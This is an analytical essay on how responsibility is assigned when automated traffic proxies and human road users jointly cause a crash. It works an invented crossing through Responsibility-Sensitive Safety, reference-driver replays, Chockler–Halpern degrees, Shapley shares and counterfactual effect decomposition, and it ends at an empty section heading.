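# Who is responsible when automated proxies and human road users jointly cause an outcome

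## What happens when automated proxies and people share a road

When two drivers collide, police, insurers and courts usually ask what each driver did and whether it was careful enough. That question is harder to answer when software makes some of the driving decisions, and harder still if the software also bargains over the road on somebody's behalf. A proxy is an automated agent that acts in traffic for a person or company, its principal, and follows the principal's preferences within limits. Proxies would share the road with human road users, meaning drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who take part in traffic without a proxy. Sometimes proxies and human road users together cause a collision, delay or near miss that no single road user's action would have caused alone. It is often unclear who should answer for such a joint outcome.

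### A proposal for traffic proxies

*From Human Negotiation to Agent Negotiation* (Jansen, 2026) proposes giving each road user a "personal mobility agent", a proxy that stores the user's preferences and negotiates with other agents under shared safety rules. It is a position paper for a workshop on human–computer interaction and presents no algorithm, prototype, user study or deployed system.

Jansen motivates the idea with a scene at a crossing. A passenger sits in an automated ride-sharing vehicle while a cyclist approaches from the side, a delivery robot moves along the pavement and a pedestrian prepares to cross. The vehicle slows earlier than the passenger expects, apparently for the pedestrian. The cyclist accelerates and goes first, and the robot pauses because of some internal policy. The passenger cannot know whether the vehicle was cautious because of her own preferences, the cyclist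 or infrastructure data she never saw. She also cannot instruct the vehicle to be more assertive in light traffic while leaving pedestrians plenty of room. Jansen thinks explaining each manoeuvre would not help her much, because she would have to follow the whole situation closely enough to judge the explanation, which will be unrealistic in traffic with many kinds of automated and human actors.

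Users should give their proxies a delegation policy, a set of standing instructions and preferences, instead of negotiating individual manoeuvres themselves. The proxy then has three jobs. It models the user's preferences, which cover acceptable gaps, acceleration, comfort limits, willingness to yield, and tolerance for delays and detours. It negotiates with other proxies, so that when two vehicles reach a merge, each proxy proposes a manoeuvre that suits its user and the two agree on one that the safety rules allow. It also reports results to the user, such as "merged conservatively due to comfort policy", and lets the user inspect and revise the policy.

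Jansen imagines that the agent would build a preference model from a few onboarding questions and perhaps a calibration drive, then adjust it according to which manoeuvres the user accepts or overrides. The user could also edit the policy directly. She may therefore end up with a policy that she only partly wrote, which matters when someone wants to hold her responsible for it.

Jansen expects many road users to have no such agent. A proxy can exchange preferences and constraints with another proxy as data, but it has to guess a cyclist's intentions from how she moves. He also concedes that negotiation among agents may obscure responsibility, and suggests research on mechanisms that would tell apart four sources of a proxy's behaviour:

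- a safety constraint, a limit that the proxy may not cross whatever its principal prefers;
- the principal's delegation policy;
- inferred behaviour, what the proxy predicts a human road user will do;
- a negotiated compromise, a course of action that two or more proxies settle on together and that none of them would have chosen alone.

The list omits infrastructure data, which puzzled the passenger in Jansen's own scene, and simple mistakes by the proxy. If a car misreads a cyclist, "inferred behaviour" correctly describes what the car responded to, but a reader cannot tell from that label whether the cyclist rode oddly or the car predicted badly. Any attribution, meaning an account of which agents or inputs produced an outcome and how much each contributed, would have to separate those two causes.

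### An invented crossing

The following scene is invented. It gives the competing views of responsibility one set of facts to work on.

An automated car approaches a crossing at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. Its passenger has set the policy "be assertive in light traffic". A delivery company's robot needs to cross the same stretch of road, and the two proxies agree that the car will go first. A cyclist is coming from the side. The car's proxy predicts that she will yield, but she speeds up, and the car brakes hard. A human-driven van 12 m behind, travelling at 10 m/s, runs into it.

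To check what mattered, suppose both vehicles brake at 7 m/s² and the van driver starts braking 1.2 seconds after the car does. A vehicle at speed *v* that brakes at rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. The car stops in 64/14, or about 4.6 m, which leaves the van 16.6 m of road. The van covers 12 m before its driver brakes and needs another 7.1 m to stop. That total of 19.1 m is more than the road available, so the van hits the stationary car at 6 m/s.

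Changing any one of several things would have prevented the crash. At 8 m/s, the van would have stopped in 14.2 m, with 2.4 m to spare. If the car had approached cautiously enough to slow at 3 m/s² instead of 7, it would have rolled 10.7 m, and the van would have stopped about 3.5 m short of it. If the cyclist had yielded, the car would have had no reason to brake. And if the car would have slowed early and gently had the robot insisted on going first, then the agreement was also necessary for the crash, although the robot stood still throughout and touched nobody.

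All four of Jansen's sources contributed to what happened in these few seconds. The car approached briskly because of the delegation policy, did not slow for the robot because of the negotiated compromise, and did not slow for the cyclist because of inferred behaviour. It then stopped hard because of a safety constraint. A report that named only the safety constraint would describe the braking accurately but leave out nearly everything that made it necessary. In his research direction, Jansen asks which source drove a behaviour, a question that fits a single manoeuvre better than a sequence like this one.

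### Four kinds of responsibility

People arguing about the crossing can easily misunderstand each other, because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four of them, building on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The right-hand column below applies these distinctions to the invented scene.

| Kind | What it requires | At the crossing |
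|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one | The passenger (through her policy), the car, the robot, the cyclist and the van driver all qualify |
| Role | Having a task, a moral duty or a legal duty that comes with a position | The proxies have tasks; people and companies can also have duties, such as driving or designing with care |
| Legal | Being liable to punishment or to pay compensation | Only people and companies are candidates |
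| Moral | Having caused the outcome voluntarily, with control over it and reasonable foresight; blame also requires falling short of a duty or standard | Only people and companies are candidates |

For causation, Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. The test separates causes from non-causes but does not rank them, so the robot's agreement and the van's speed are both causes, with neither ranked above the other. Causal responsibility in this sense covers only how an agent's action contributed to the outcome, not whether the agent deserves blame or must pay. Determining how much each contributed requires a further measure.

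An actor must have caused an outcome to be liable or morally responsible for it, but causing it is not enough for either. Negligence, the most common civil claim for accidents in common-law countries, requires a legal duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind the duty was meant to cover. The cyclist is plainly a cause of the crash, but whether she breached a duty depends on who had priority at the crossing, which the causal account does not include.

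Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can be causes and have tasks, but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. They rule out legal responsibility because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and moral responsibility because AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do, and so are not voluntary actors. The framework assumes this more than it argues for it, though it is the mainstream view in both law and philosophy. At the crossing, two of the decision-makers, the car's proxy and the robot, can therefore help cause the outcome without being morally or legally responsible for it, so any blame or liability for their conduct has to go to a person or a company.

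Porter and colleagues test the framework on a fictitious collision at sea. A crewless ship loses its link to a remote operator on shore and switches to autonomous mode. Salt has built up on its cameras, its collision-avoidance system fails to classify another vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. Porter and colleagues assume that six parties have legal duties: the communications provider, the remote operator, the ship's owner, its manufacturer, the sensor maker and the company behind the avoidance software. The operator is not morally responsible for failing to send a steering command, since the link was down, but she might still be to blame if she could have raised an alarm and did not. Tracing the software's failure to a person or company may be extremely complicated, and a claimant may prefer to sue whoever made or maintained the cameras because that case is easier to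 prove.

The example shows that the framework can handle a long supply chain, but includes only one automated vessel and no negotiation. The crossing adds a second proxy with a different principal, and an agreement between the two proxies.

### Why joint outcomes resist assignment

Jansen presents distributed responsibility as an existing concern in research on multi-agent automation, and cites *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) as an example. That paper gives the claim only modest support. It introduces a research project on how autonomous agents should handle ethical conflicts, and works through four cases. In one, an automated car must decide whether to swerve to avoid an oncoming vehicle. If it stays in lane, the other vehicle causes the accident, but if it swerves, it may be responsible for a new one. In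 another, software assistants negotiate meeting times for their users, which is close to what traffic proxies would do. Belloni and colleagues identify features that ethical conflicts share, including that several agents act without central control and that "being responsible" is at stake. They do not offer a method for attributing responsibility or explain how to divide it among several agents.

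Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. He argued for judging each official by what that person caused and willed, and rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability that computer systems raise (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*).

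At the crossing, the robot affected the van only through the car, and the passenger's policy affected it only through the proxy's choices about speed and gaps. Each step looked reasonable when it happened. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, note that an act can be safe at the time and still push a system towards a failure that later becomes unavoidable. Letting the car go first was such an act, harmless in itself and part of a crash only because of what the cyclist and the van driver did afterwards.

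An outcome can also be overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use an old legal puzzle in which one enemy poisons a traveller's water canteen, a second enemy empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. The traveller would have died even if either enemy had held back, so neither counts as a cause under a simple test of whether the death would have happened without him. In the crossing as described, removing any one contribution prevents the crash, so everyone counts as a cause under the same test. The crossing would resemble the canteen case if a pedestrian stepped in front of the car just as the cyclist sped up, and either alone would have forced the same hard stop. Neither the cyclist nor the pedestrian would then count as a cause under the simple test. Both would count under the NESS test, but it does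 not determine their shares.

The evidence is scattered as well. Yazdanpanah and colleagues expect the main evidence after a crash between automated vehicles to be log files stored in the vehicles and in the cloud. In the invented scene, the car's company would hold the passenger's policy and the prediction about the cyclist, while the robot's company would hold its reasons for giving way. The only record of the cyclist's reasons would be her memory, and she may not remember them. Privacy makes this worse. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe a vehicle that legitimately keeps its plans private on its owner's instructions, which leaves another vehicle without the information it needed to avoid a collision. They also think it is impractical to record every action and message, and they want formal methods to determine the minimum that must be kept.

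An agreement between proxies can make traffic more predictable for the parties to it without making it more predictable for the people nearby. The cyclist had no chance to accept or refuse the agreement between the car and the robot, and probably did not know about it. The car's proxy only predicted her movements. The van driver saw only a car moving steadily and then braking. Something similar happens in Porter and colleagues' collision at sea, where people on the crewed vessel can read the other ship's position, course and speed from a tracking system, but not its planned movements. By the time they understand that it will not turn, they have no room to evade it.

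All of this could happen with machines that behave exactly as their makers specified, but machines that learn raise a separate problem. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that if the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot in principle predict what it will do, they lack the control needed to be justly held responsible for it, and that under traditional ways of ascribing responsibility, nobody else is responsible either. His example is an office elevator that learns traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since it was installed. Matthias adds in a note that the manufacturer might still be responsible for a different fault, selling such an elevator without proper warnings.

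Jansen's agent, whose preference model keeps adjusting to its user, is a machine of this type. The term "responsibility gap" has been used more loosely since 2004, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues apply it to cases where a group is clearly responsible but the individual shares are unclear. The two senses call for different remedies. At the crossing, a gap in the newer sense would call for a way to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved. A gap in Matthias's sense would mean that some of the responsibility belongs to none of them, perhaps the part that came from what the car had learned about its passenger. Porter and colleagues reject this and hold that responsibility must lie with people and institutions somewhere in the system's life, however hard that is to trace.

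## The view that fault follows from broken driving rules

Some engineers prefer not to divide a joint outcome among everyone who contributed to it, and ask only who broke a driving rule.

This view has considerable advantages. Drivers can learn the rules before they set out, but they cannot know in advance what share of the blame for a future crash a court or a formula will assign to them. Investigators can check for a breach using recorded positions and speeds, without reading the passenger's policy or the proxy's prediction about the cyclist, and without relying on the cyclist to remember why she sped up. They can check the van driver's conduct in the same way, even though the driver keeps no log.

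Hasuo (2022) compares such rules to contracts in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to one well-known set of them. Each road user follows the rules and may plan on others doing the same, and whoever breaks them is liable for the resulting collision. He adds that makers of automated vehicles currently cannot tell where their liability ends, which discourages them from deploying the technology, and that such rules would make that limit clear.

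### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The rules that Hasuo describes come from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, who developed them at Mobileye, a driving technology company. The researchers concede that no car can be guaranteed to avoid crashes, since a car in the middle of a busy highway cannot escape if the cars around it close in. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

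Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, based on five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

For two cars in one lane, the first rule becomes a safe distance, based on a pessimistic story about what might happen next. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The driver behind takes the full response time to react, accelerates throughout it, and then brakes only at a required minimum rate. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time. The smallest such gap is

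*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the greatest acceleration during it. The rear car must then brake at a rate of at least *b*, and *B* is the hardest braking its driver has to expect ahead. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance in which the front car stops.

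A similar formula covers sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last determines what each driver must do. A car that drifts towards one in the next lane has to stop drifting, and a car that closes in on the one ahead has to brake.

That required action is called the proper response. In the single-lane case, the rear driver may do anything for *ρ* seconds except accelerate faster than *a*, and must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again. The front driver must not brake harder than *B*. A driver is responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response beforehand. Following too closely creates a dangerous situation, but does not by itself put the driver at fault.

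Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone responds properly, nobody collides. They take the dangerous moments one at a time and show that each ends safely. This theorem justifies blaming somebody after a crash, because the crash is evidence that somebody broke the rules.

Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, rewrote an early version of that argument in formal logic and found a weakness in it. The argument assumed that each car knows the others' positions and speeds without delay. Roohi and colleagues argue informally that if observations arrive late, cars that follow the policy can still crash, and two cars can identify different moments as the start of the danger. Nobody who follows the policy is responsible for an accident even then, but this follows from the definition of responsibility. They left open whether every accident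 has a responsible party, so there may be crashes for which nobody is at fault under the rules.

### The verdict on the van

In the invented scene, the van is travelling at 10 m/s, 12 m behind a car doing 8 m/s. Suppose that a regulator has set the response time at 0.5 seconds, the acceleration limit at 2 m/s², the van's minimum braking at 4 m/s² and the hardest braking ahead at 8 m/s². The required gap is then

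*d* = 5 + 0.25 + 15.125 − 4 ≈ 16.4 m

so the van is 4.4 m too close. To find fault, an investigator also has to show that the driver responded badly. If both vehicles had been holding their speeds, the van was gaining 2 m every second, and the gap fell below 16.4 m about 2.2 seconds before the car braked. The driver should have been braking from half a second after that. In fact the driver started 1.2 seconds after the car did, which was 2.9 seconds too late. The car braked at 7 m/s², within the 8 m/s² limit. RSS therefore makes the van driver responsible for the crash and clears the car.

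This verdict stays the same under some changes in the parameters. Hasuo quotes an example set with a response time of 0.3 seconds and the other three values unchanged. This reduces the required gap to 13.1 m, which is still more than the van had. If the regulator expected the van to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, a gap of 11.3 m would be enough, and the van would have been at a safe distance when the car braked. Its driver would still be at fault, but for reacting too slowly instead of following too closely.

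The calculation leaves out the cyclist, the agreement with the robot and the passenger's instruction to be assertive. The cyclist is missing because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the model to consider two road users at a time. A car checks its distance from each other road user separately and then applies the strictest resulting limit, which keeps the computation manageable and prevents contradictory demands.

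An investigator could run a second check on the car and the cyclist, whose result would depend on who had priority. If the cyclist had priority, the car should have been able to stop clear of her path by braking at an ordinary 4 m/s², and its braking at 7 m/s² suggests that it had come too close. But the two never touched, so there was no accident between them to assign responsibility for.

This view leaves out the policy and the agreement for a different reason. The rules set outer limits, and a proxy can choose any speed or make any agreement within them. A defender of RSS can accept this and say that a finding of fault was never meant to be a list of causes. That answer is fair for the van driver, who did follow too closely. But an investigator who stops at fault will not find out whether assertive policies and private agreements make such crashes more common.

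### When the rule-breaker is not in the crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a case that their definition does not settle. A yellow car follows a red car along a highway at a safe distance. The red car hides a blue car that has stopped further ahead in the lane. At the last moment, the red car swerves around the blue car. The yellow car cannot swerve, perhaps because another car is beside it, and hits the blue car from behind.

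The yellow car's driver broke no rule, because the rules allow drivers to assume that the car in front is responding properly to whatever is in front of it. Without that assumption, the yellow car would always need room to stop for an obstacle it could not see. At 30 m/s, that is about 45 m even if it brakes hard, at 10 m/s², and highway drivers often leave much less. The red car responded improperly to the blue car but was not in the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether the red car can be blamed.

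The theorem still holds here, because the crash would not have happened if everyone had followed the rules. Yet under the definition, neither party to the crash is responsible for it. If the cyclist at the crossing should have given way, she is in much the same position as the red car. One could repair the definition by holding such rule-breakers responsible for what their conduct led to, but that requires a judgement about causation, which the rule-based view was supposed to make unnecessary.

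### Whether people can follow the rules

A machine can measure a gap of 16.4 m and start braking half a second after the gap becomes unsafe. The van driver had no such measurement, did not know how hard the car ahead could brake, and took 1.2 seconds to react. If the rules require more than people can do, human road users will be at fault in many crashes with automated vehicles only because they are slower and less exact.

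The problem is worse for pedestrians. RSS gives them their own routes, priorities and parameters. In one example, a woman is running along a residential road at 10 km/h. Cars must not enter her path less than about 15 m ahead of her, but if a car enters from further away and she runs into it, she is responsible. However, the parameters Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for this example seem to produce a distance of about 5 m. They appear to have miscalculated the limit in their own model, so a runner could hardly know it.

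Defenders can reply that nobody has to do the calculation. The five rules are familiar, and many learner drivers are taught to stay two seconds behind the car in front. At the van's speed that is 20 m, well over what the formula requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want regulators to choose the parameters, and accept that the values may differ between people and machines. Automated cars would also have to take evasive action when someone else breaks a rule, if they can do so safely.

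Allowing people a longer response time, however, makes the rule harder to satisfy. If the regulator allows the van driver 1.2 seconds, the required gap grows to 28.7 m, nearly three seconds of driving. That gap is reasonable for a slow driver on a quiet road, but in dense traffic other cars would probably move into it. Regulators also cannot simply choose pessimistic values. If they assumed that the car ahead could brake infinitely hard, every driver would have to treat it as stationary, and traffic would barely move.

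The defenders' reply is more convincing for the van driver than for the cyclist, because people learn about following distance when they learn to drive. A cyclist may never have had any training, and has no ordinary way to find out what cyclist speeds and gaps a car's software is designed for.

### Comparing a driver with a reference driver

A rule can also describe a driver instead of a distance. Investigators replay an encounter in simulation, replacing the real driver with a careful one. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, they conclude that the real driver should have avoided it too. The simulated driver's conduct is the reference behaviour, to which they compare the real driver's conduct.

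UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, already works this way. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the regulation separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating a skilled and attentive human driver in three types of scenario. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that the regulation offers two models of a competent and careful driver, one of them a Japanese model based on reaction time.

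The other is the fuzzy safety model, whose formulas appear in the May 2026 preprint *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues). RSS divides gaps into safe and unsafe, whereas the fuzzy model grades the danger from 0 to 1 and has the simulated driver brake accordingly. The driver brakes at up to 4 m/s² if a sudden stop ahead would cause trouble, and at up to 6 m/s² if a collision is already close. Braking begins after 0.75 seconds and builds up over a fraction of a second.

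When these formulas are applied to the van, the result depends heavily on where the replay starts. (The calculation leaves out the model's preliminary check for a vehicle moving in from the side.) If the replay starts when the car brakes, with the van already 12 m behind at 10 m/s, the reference driver crashes too, because stopping takes at least 18.1 m and only 16.6 m is available. If it starts five seconds earlier, the reference driver begins to ease off soon after the gap falls below 19.4 m, has slowed to roughly 8.5 m/s by the time the car brakes, and stops with room to spare. The crash therefore counts as unpreventable in the first replay and as the van driver's fault in the second. RSS handles this better because it judges the driver from the moment the situation became dangerous.

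Xiao and colleagues used reference drivers to sort simulated crashes. Using traffic scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, they trained one vehicle to provoke collisions with an automated car and obtained 408. For each collision, they kept the provoking vehicle's movements fixed and the automated car on its original path, but let a reference driver control the car's braking. If the reference driver avoided the crash, they attributed the original collision to the automated car. They then repeated this with recordings from Chinese highways and a German roundabout, without retraining the provoking vehicle.

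| Reference driver | City streets | Highways | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy safety model | 88.7% | 76.4% | 57.5% |
| Japanese model | 79.7% | 63.8% | 52.0% |
| RSS | 97.1% | 80.9% | 70.7% |

*Share of simulated collisions attributable to the automated car, from Xiao and colleagues.*

On city streets, all three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the collisions and none of them avoided 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, whether the automated car was at fault depended on which of these careful drivers it was compared with. Xiao and colleagues regard these disagreements as useful information about borderline cases, which seems right for testing, but in a dispute between two insurers the choice of reference driver could determine who pays.

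Xiao and colleagues built their method to produce avoidable collisions, so the high percentages are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. When they applied the fuzzy model to collisions from three other crash generators, between 7.3% and 44.8% were attributable to the automated car.

The test also works mainly for longitudinal conflicts, in which one vehicle closes in on another along its path. The reference drivers can brake but not steer, and steering might have prevented some collisions that braking could not. The fuzzy model's figures are therefore a lower bound on how many of the collisions were preventable, and Xiao and colleagues think the restriction to braking helps explain the low figures for the roundabout. The study included only vehicles, with only one provoking vehicle active at a time. Xiao and colleagues say that cyclists and pedestrians would need their own responsibility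 rules.

The test suits the van at the crossing reasonably well, since nothing the van did made the car brake and the car's movements can therefore stay fixed. Testing the car would be harder, because a more careful car would have slowed earlier and more gently, and the van driver would probably have reacted. A replay that kept the van's recorded movements fixed would miss that reaction.

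## The view that responsibility is a share of causation

Driving rules give a separate verdict on each party, and the RSS verdict on the van does not cover the cyclist, the robot or the passenger. Other researchers prefer to divide responsibility for a joint outcome among everyone who contributed to it, because some contributors matter much more than others and a verdict does not show this. Shares could help an insurer split a bill, or help an engineer find the change that would prevent the most crashes. They could also cover the red car that swerved around a stopped vehicle and so contributed to a crash it was not in.

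Shares of this kind measure causal responsibility only, not blame or liability.

### From a yes-or-no test to a degree

The simple counterfactual test treats every cause of the original crash alike, and it misses causes when an outcome is overdetermined. In the version of the crossing where a pedestrian steps out just as the cyclist speeds up, the test counts neither person's action as a cause.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) deals with this by counting changes. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent alone could change the outcome. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any single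 vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At the crossing with the pedestrian, the cyclist and the pedestrian each have a degree of 1/2.

However, these degrees are not shares. At the original crossing, four agents each have a degree of 1, which does not help an insurer divide the bill among them.

The NESS test also works in cases of overdetermination. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts it to agents who choose strategies. An agent is responsible if its conduct and that of some group together guarantee the outcome whatever everyone else does, but the group's conduct alone does not. This is still a yes-or-no test, and on a slippery road few combinations of choices guarantee any outcome. The paper uses the Shapley value to measure how much each agent contributed.

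### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a total among contributors. Imagine the contributors joining a group one at a time. Each of them raises the total by some amount on joining, and that amount may depend on who is already there. A contributor's share is the average of these amounts over every possible order of joining:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

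The sum runs over every group *S* that does not include contributor *i*. There are *n* contributors, |*S*| is the group's size, and *v*(*S*) is the total it produces. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the group. The same rule can divide one decision among its inputs, or divide a loss of room to move among the road users who caused it.

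To divide responsibility for a crash, Mu and Najib define *v*(*S*) as the lowest crash probability possible when the agents in *S* do what they actually did and everyone else does whatever best prevents the crash. An agent therefore joins *S* by sticking to its actual conduct. When *S* is empty, *v* is the risk that remains even if everyone does whatever best prevents the crash.

The table below applies both measures to the invented crossing. It treats the passenger and her proxy as one contributor and assumes that better conduct by the car, the robot or the van driver would certainly have prevented the crash.

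| Contributor | Degree (Chockler and Halpern) | Shapley share | Degree, with the pedestrian | Shapley share, with the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 25% | 1 | 30% |
| Robot | 1 | 25% | 1 | 30% |
| Van driver | 1 | 25% | 1 | 30% |
| Cyclist | 1 | 25% | 1/2 | 5% |
| Pedestrian | – | – | 1/2 | 5% |

In the original crossing, the four contributions get equal shares because the crash needed all of them. This is disappointing for a method that is supposed to distinguish contributors by weight. The shares differ when some of the alternative actions are less reliable at preventing the crash. If the robot could have prevented the crash only half the time by insisting on going first, its share falls to 12.5% and the other three rise to about 29% each.

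The cyclist does the same thing in both versions, yet her share falls from 25% to 5% because somebody else also stepped out. An engineer might accept this, since stopping the cyclist alone would have achieved nothing, but it is harder to accept as a judgement about the cyclist.

### Two cars on snow

Mu and Najib's own example has two automated cars approaching a junction in snow. They crash unless at least one of them stops. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2. Car 2 fails with probability 0.6. In the case they analyse, neither car brakes, so the crash is certain. The four values of *v* are:

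- 1 when both cars do what they did;
- 0.6 when car 1 carries on and car 2 brakes, because car 2 may slide;
- 0.2 when car 2 carries on and car 1 brakes;
- 0.12 when both brake, which is the chance that both slide (0.2 × 0.6).

There are only two orders of joining, so the shares are

car 1: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

They add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither car, since the cars might have crashed even if both had braked.

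Car 1 has the larger share because its brakes would probably have worked. By not using them it gave up an 80% chance of stopping, while car 2 gave up only 40%. The same formula gives these results for the other combinations:

| What the cars do | Crash probability | Share of car 1 | Share of car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither brakes | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only car 2 brakes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Only car 1 brakes | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
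| Both brake | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

If both cars brake and still slide into each other, the formula assigns neither any share of responsibility for the crash. It measures the risk that the cars' choices created, not the outcome, which also depends on luck.

Mu and Najib also consider a case where car 2 could always stop. They think car 2 should then bear more of the responsibility than car 1 for the same conduct, and the formula gives that result. When neither car brakes, car 2's share rises from 0.24 to 0.6, and car 1's falls from 0.64 to 0.4.

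When a capable automated car meets a person, strict driving rules can count the person's limited ability against them. These shares instead lower the person's responsibility for that reason, and most of the responsibility falls on the car that could have stopped but did not. This does not penalise a company for fitting better brakes, as long as the car uses them, because a car that brakes in this example has a share of zero.

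Rewarding inability has two problems, though. First, the model has no priority rules, so the shares would be the same if car 2's driver had gone through a red light. Second, people are sometimes responsible for their own limitations. Suppose car 2 slides so often only because its owner neglected the tyres, and that with good tyres it would have stopped as reliably as car 1. Its share would then have been 0.48, so the neglect halved its share. An analyst could correct this by starting the model when the owner decided about the tyres, but would then have to justify starting there rather than at some other point.

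### Agents that weigh responsibility against reward

Mu and Najib also use the shares to look forward. They give each agent the utility

*uᵢ* = expected reward − *λ* × *φᵢ*

where *λ* sets how heavily responsibility counts against things like saving time. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

The snow example shows what this might do. Suppose that each car gains 1 unit of reward by not braking, that *λ* is 10, and that the reward does not include crash damage. Car 1, the better car, would lose at least 4.8 units in responsibility by carrying on, so it brakes. Car 2, the worse car, then loses only 0.8 units by carrying on and gains 1, so it does not brake, and the crash risk is 20%. If *λ* were 15, car 2 would brake as well and the risk would fall to 12%.

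Somebody would therefore have to choose *λ* for traffic proxies. If it were part of the delegation policy, a principal could make her proxy pushier by giving responsibility less weight, so it probably belongs among the safety constraints. The equilibrium also depends on everyone knowing the stakes and calculating correctly, which is reasonable to assume of two proxies but not of a cyclist.

### Effects that pass through other agents

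The robot's agreement at the crossing affected the outcome only through what the car and the van driver did next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate such indirect effects. The method estimates how much the outcome would have changed if one action had been different, then splits that total effect into a part that passes through all the agents' later choices and a part that passes through the state of the world.

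Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI system recommends treatments, and a clinician can override it. At step 10 the clinician accepts a recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually fails. Had the clinician given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. Triantafyllou and colleagues split this effect as follows:

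1. They keep the ventilation at step 10, but have the clinician and the AI system act afterwards as they would have acted if the patient had received vasopressors. The chance of success rises from 0 to 0.374. This part passes through later choices.
2. They keep those later choices and also change the treatment at step 10. The chance rises by another 0.446, to 0.82. This part passes through the patient's condition.

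Triantafyllou and colleagues found in a separate grid-world experiment that the two parts need not add up to the total if the second is instead measured by changing the treatment while keeping everyone's later choices as they actually were. This is because a new treatment and new later choices can strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

They use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI system, and the larger portion goes to the AI system's later choices. This could affect blame, because a clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI system might be expected to foresee how a treatment affects a patient, but not how the software will respond. They suggest that this clinician would therefore bear 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it. The other 26.5% is the part of the effect that passed through the AI system's later choices,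 and the calculation does not determine whether anyone should be held responsible for it.

A larger experiment covered 8,728 alternative actions in treatments that had failed. The sum of the clinician's and the AI system's separately measured effects differed from their combined effect by as much as 95%, while their Shapley shares always added up to it. The clinician's share shrank as the clinician's simulated trust in the AI system grew, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the system.

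The method suits the crossing because it lets other agents react, unlike a replay that fixes the van's movements. The robot would affect the outcome almost entirely through later choices by the car and the van driver. A court might decide that the robot's company should have foreseen the car's choices, because the robot and the car had just negotiated, but not the van driver's.

These calculations need strong assumptions. Two causal models can fit every observation and still imply different outcomes had someone acted otherwise, so data alone cannot show which model is right. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the hidden chance factors behind different events are independent. They also assume "noise monotonicity", which means roughly that the possible results have a fixed order, and a higher value of the chance factor never leads to a result lower in that order. They concede that assumptions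 of this kind often fail in practice. For instance, low sun at the crossing could affect the cyclist, the van driver and the car's cameras at the same time, so their errors would not be independent. They suggest calculating upper and lower bounds instead, although the resulting shares would no longer add up exactly.

### Shares in simulated traffic

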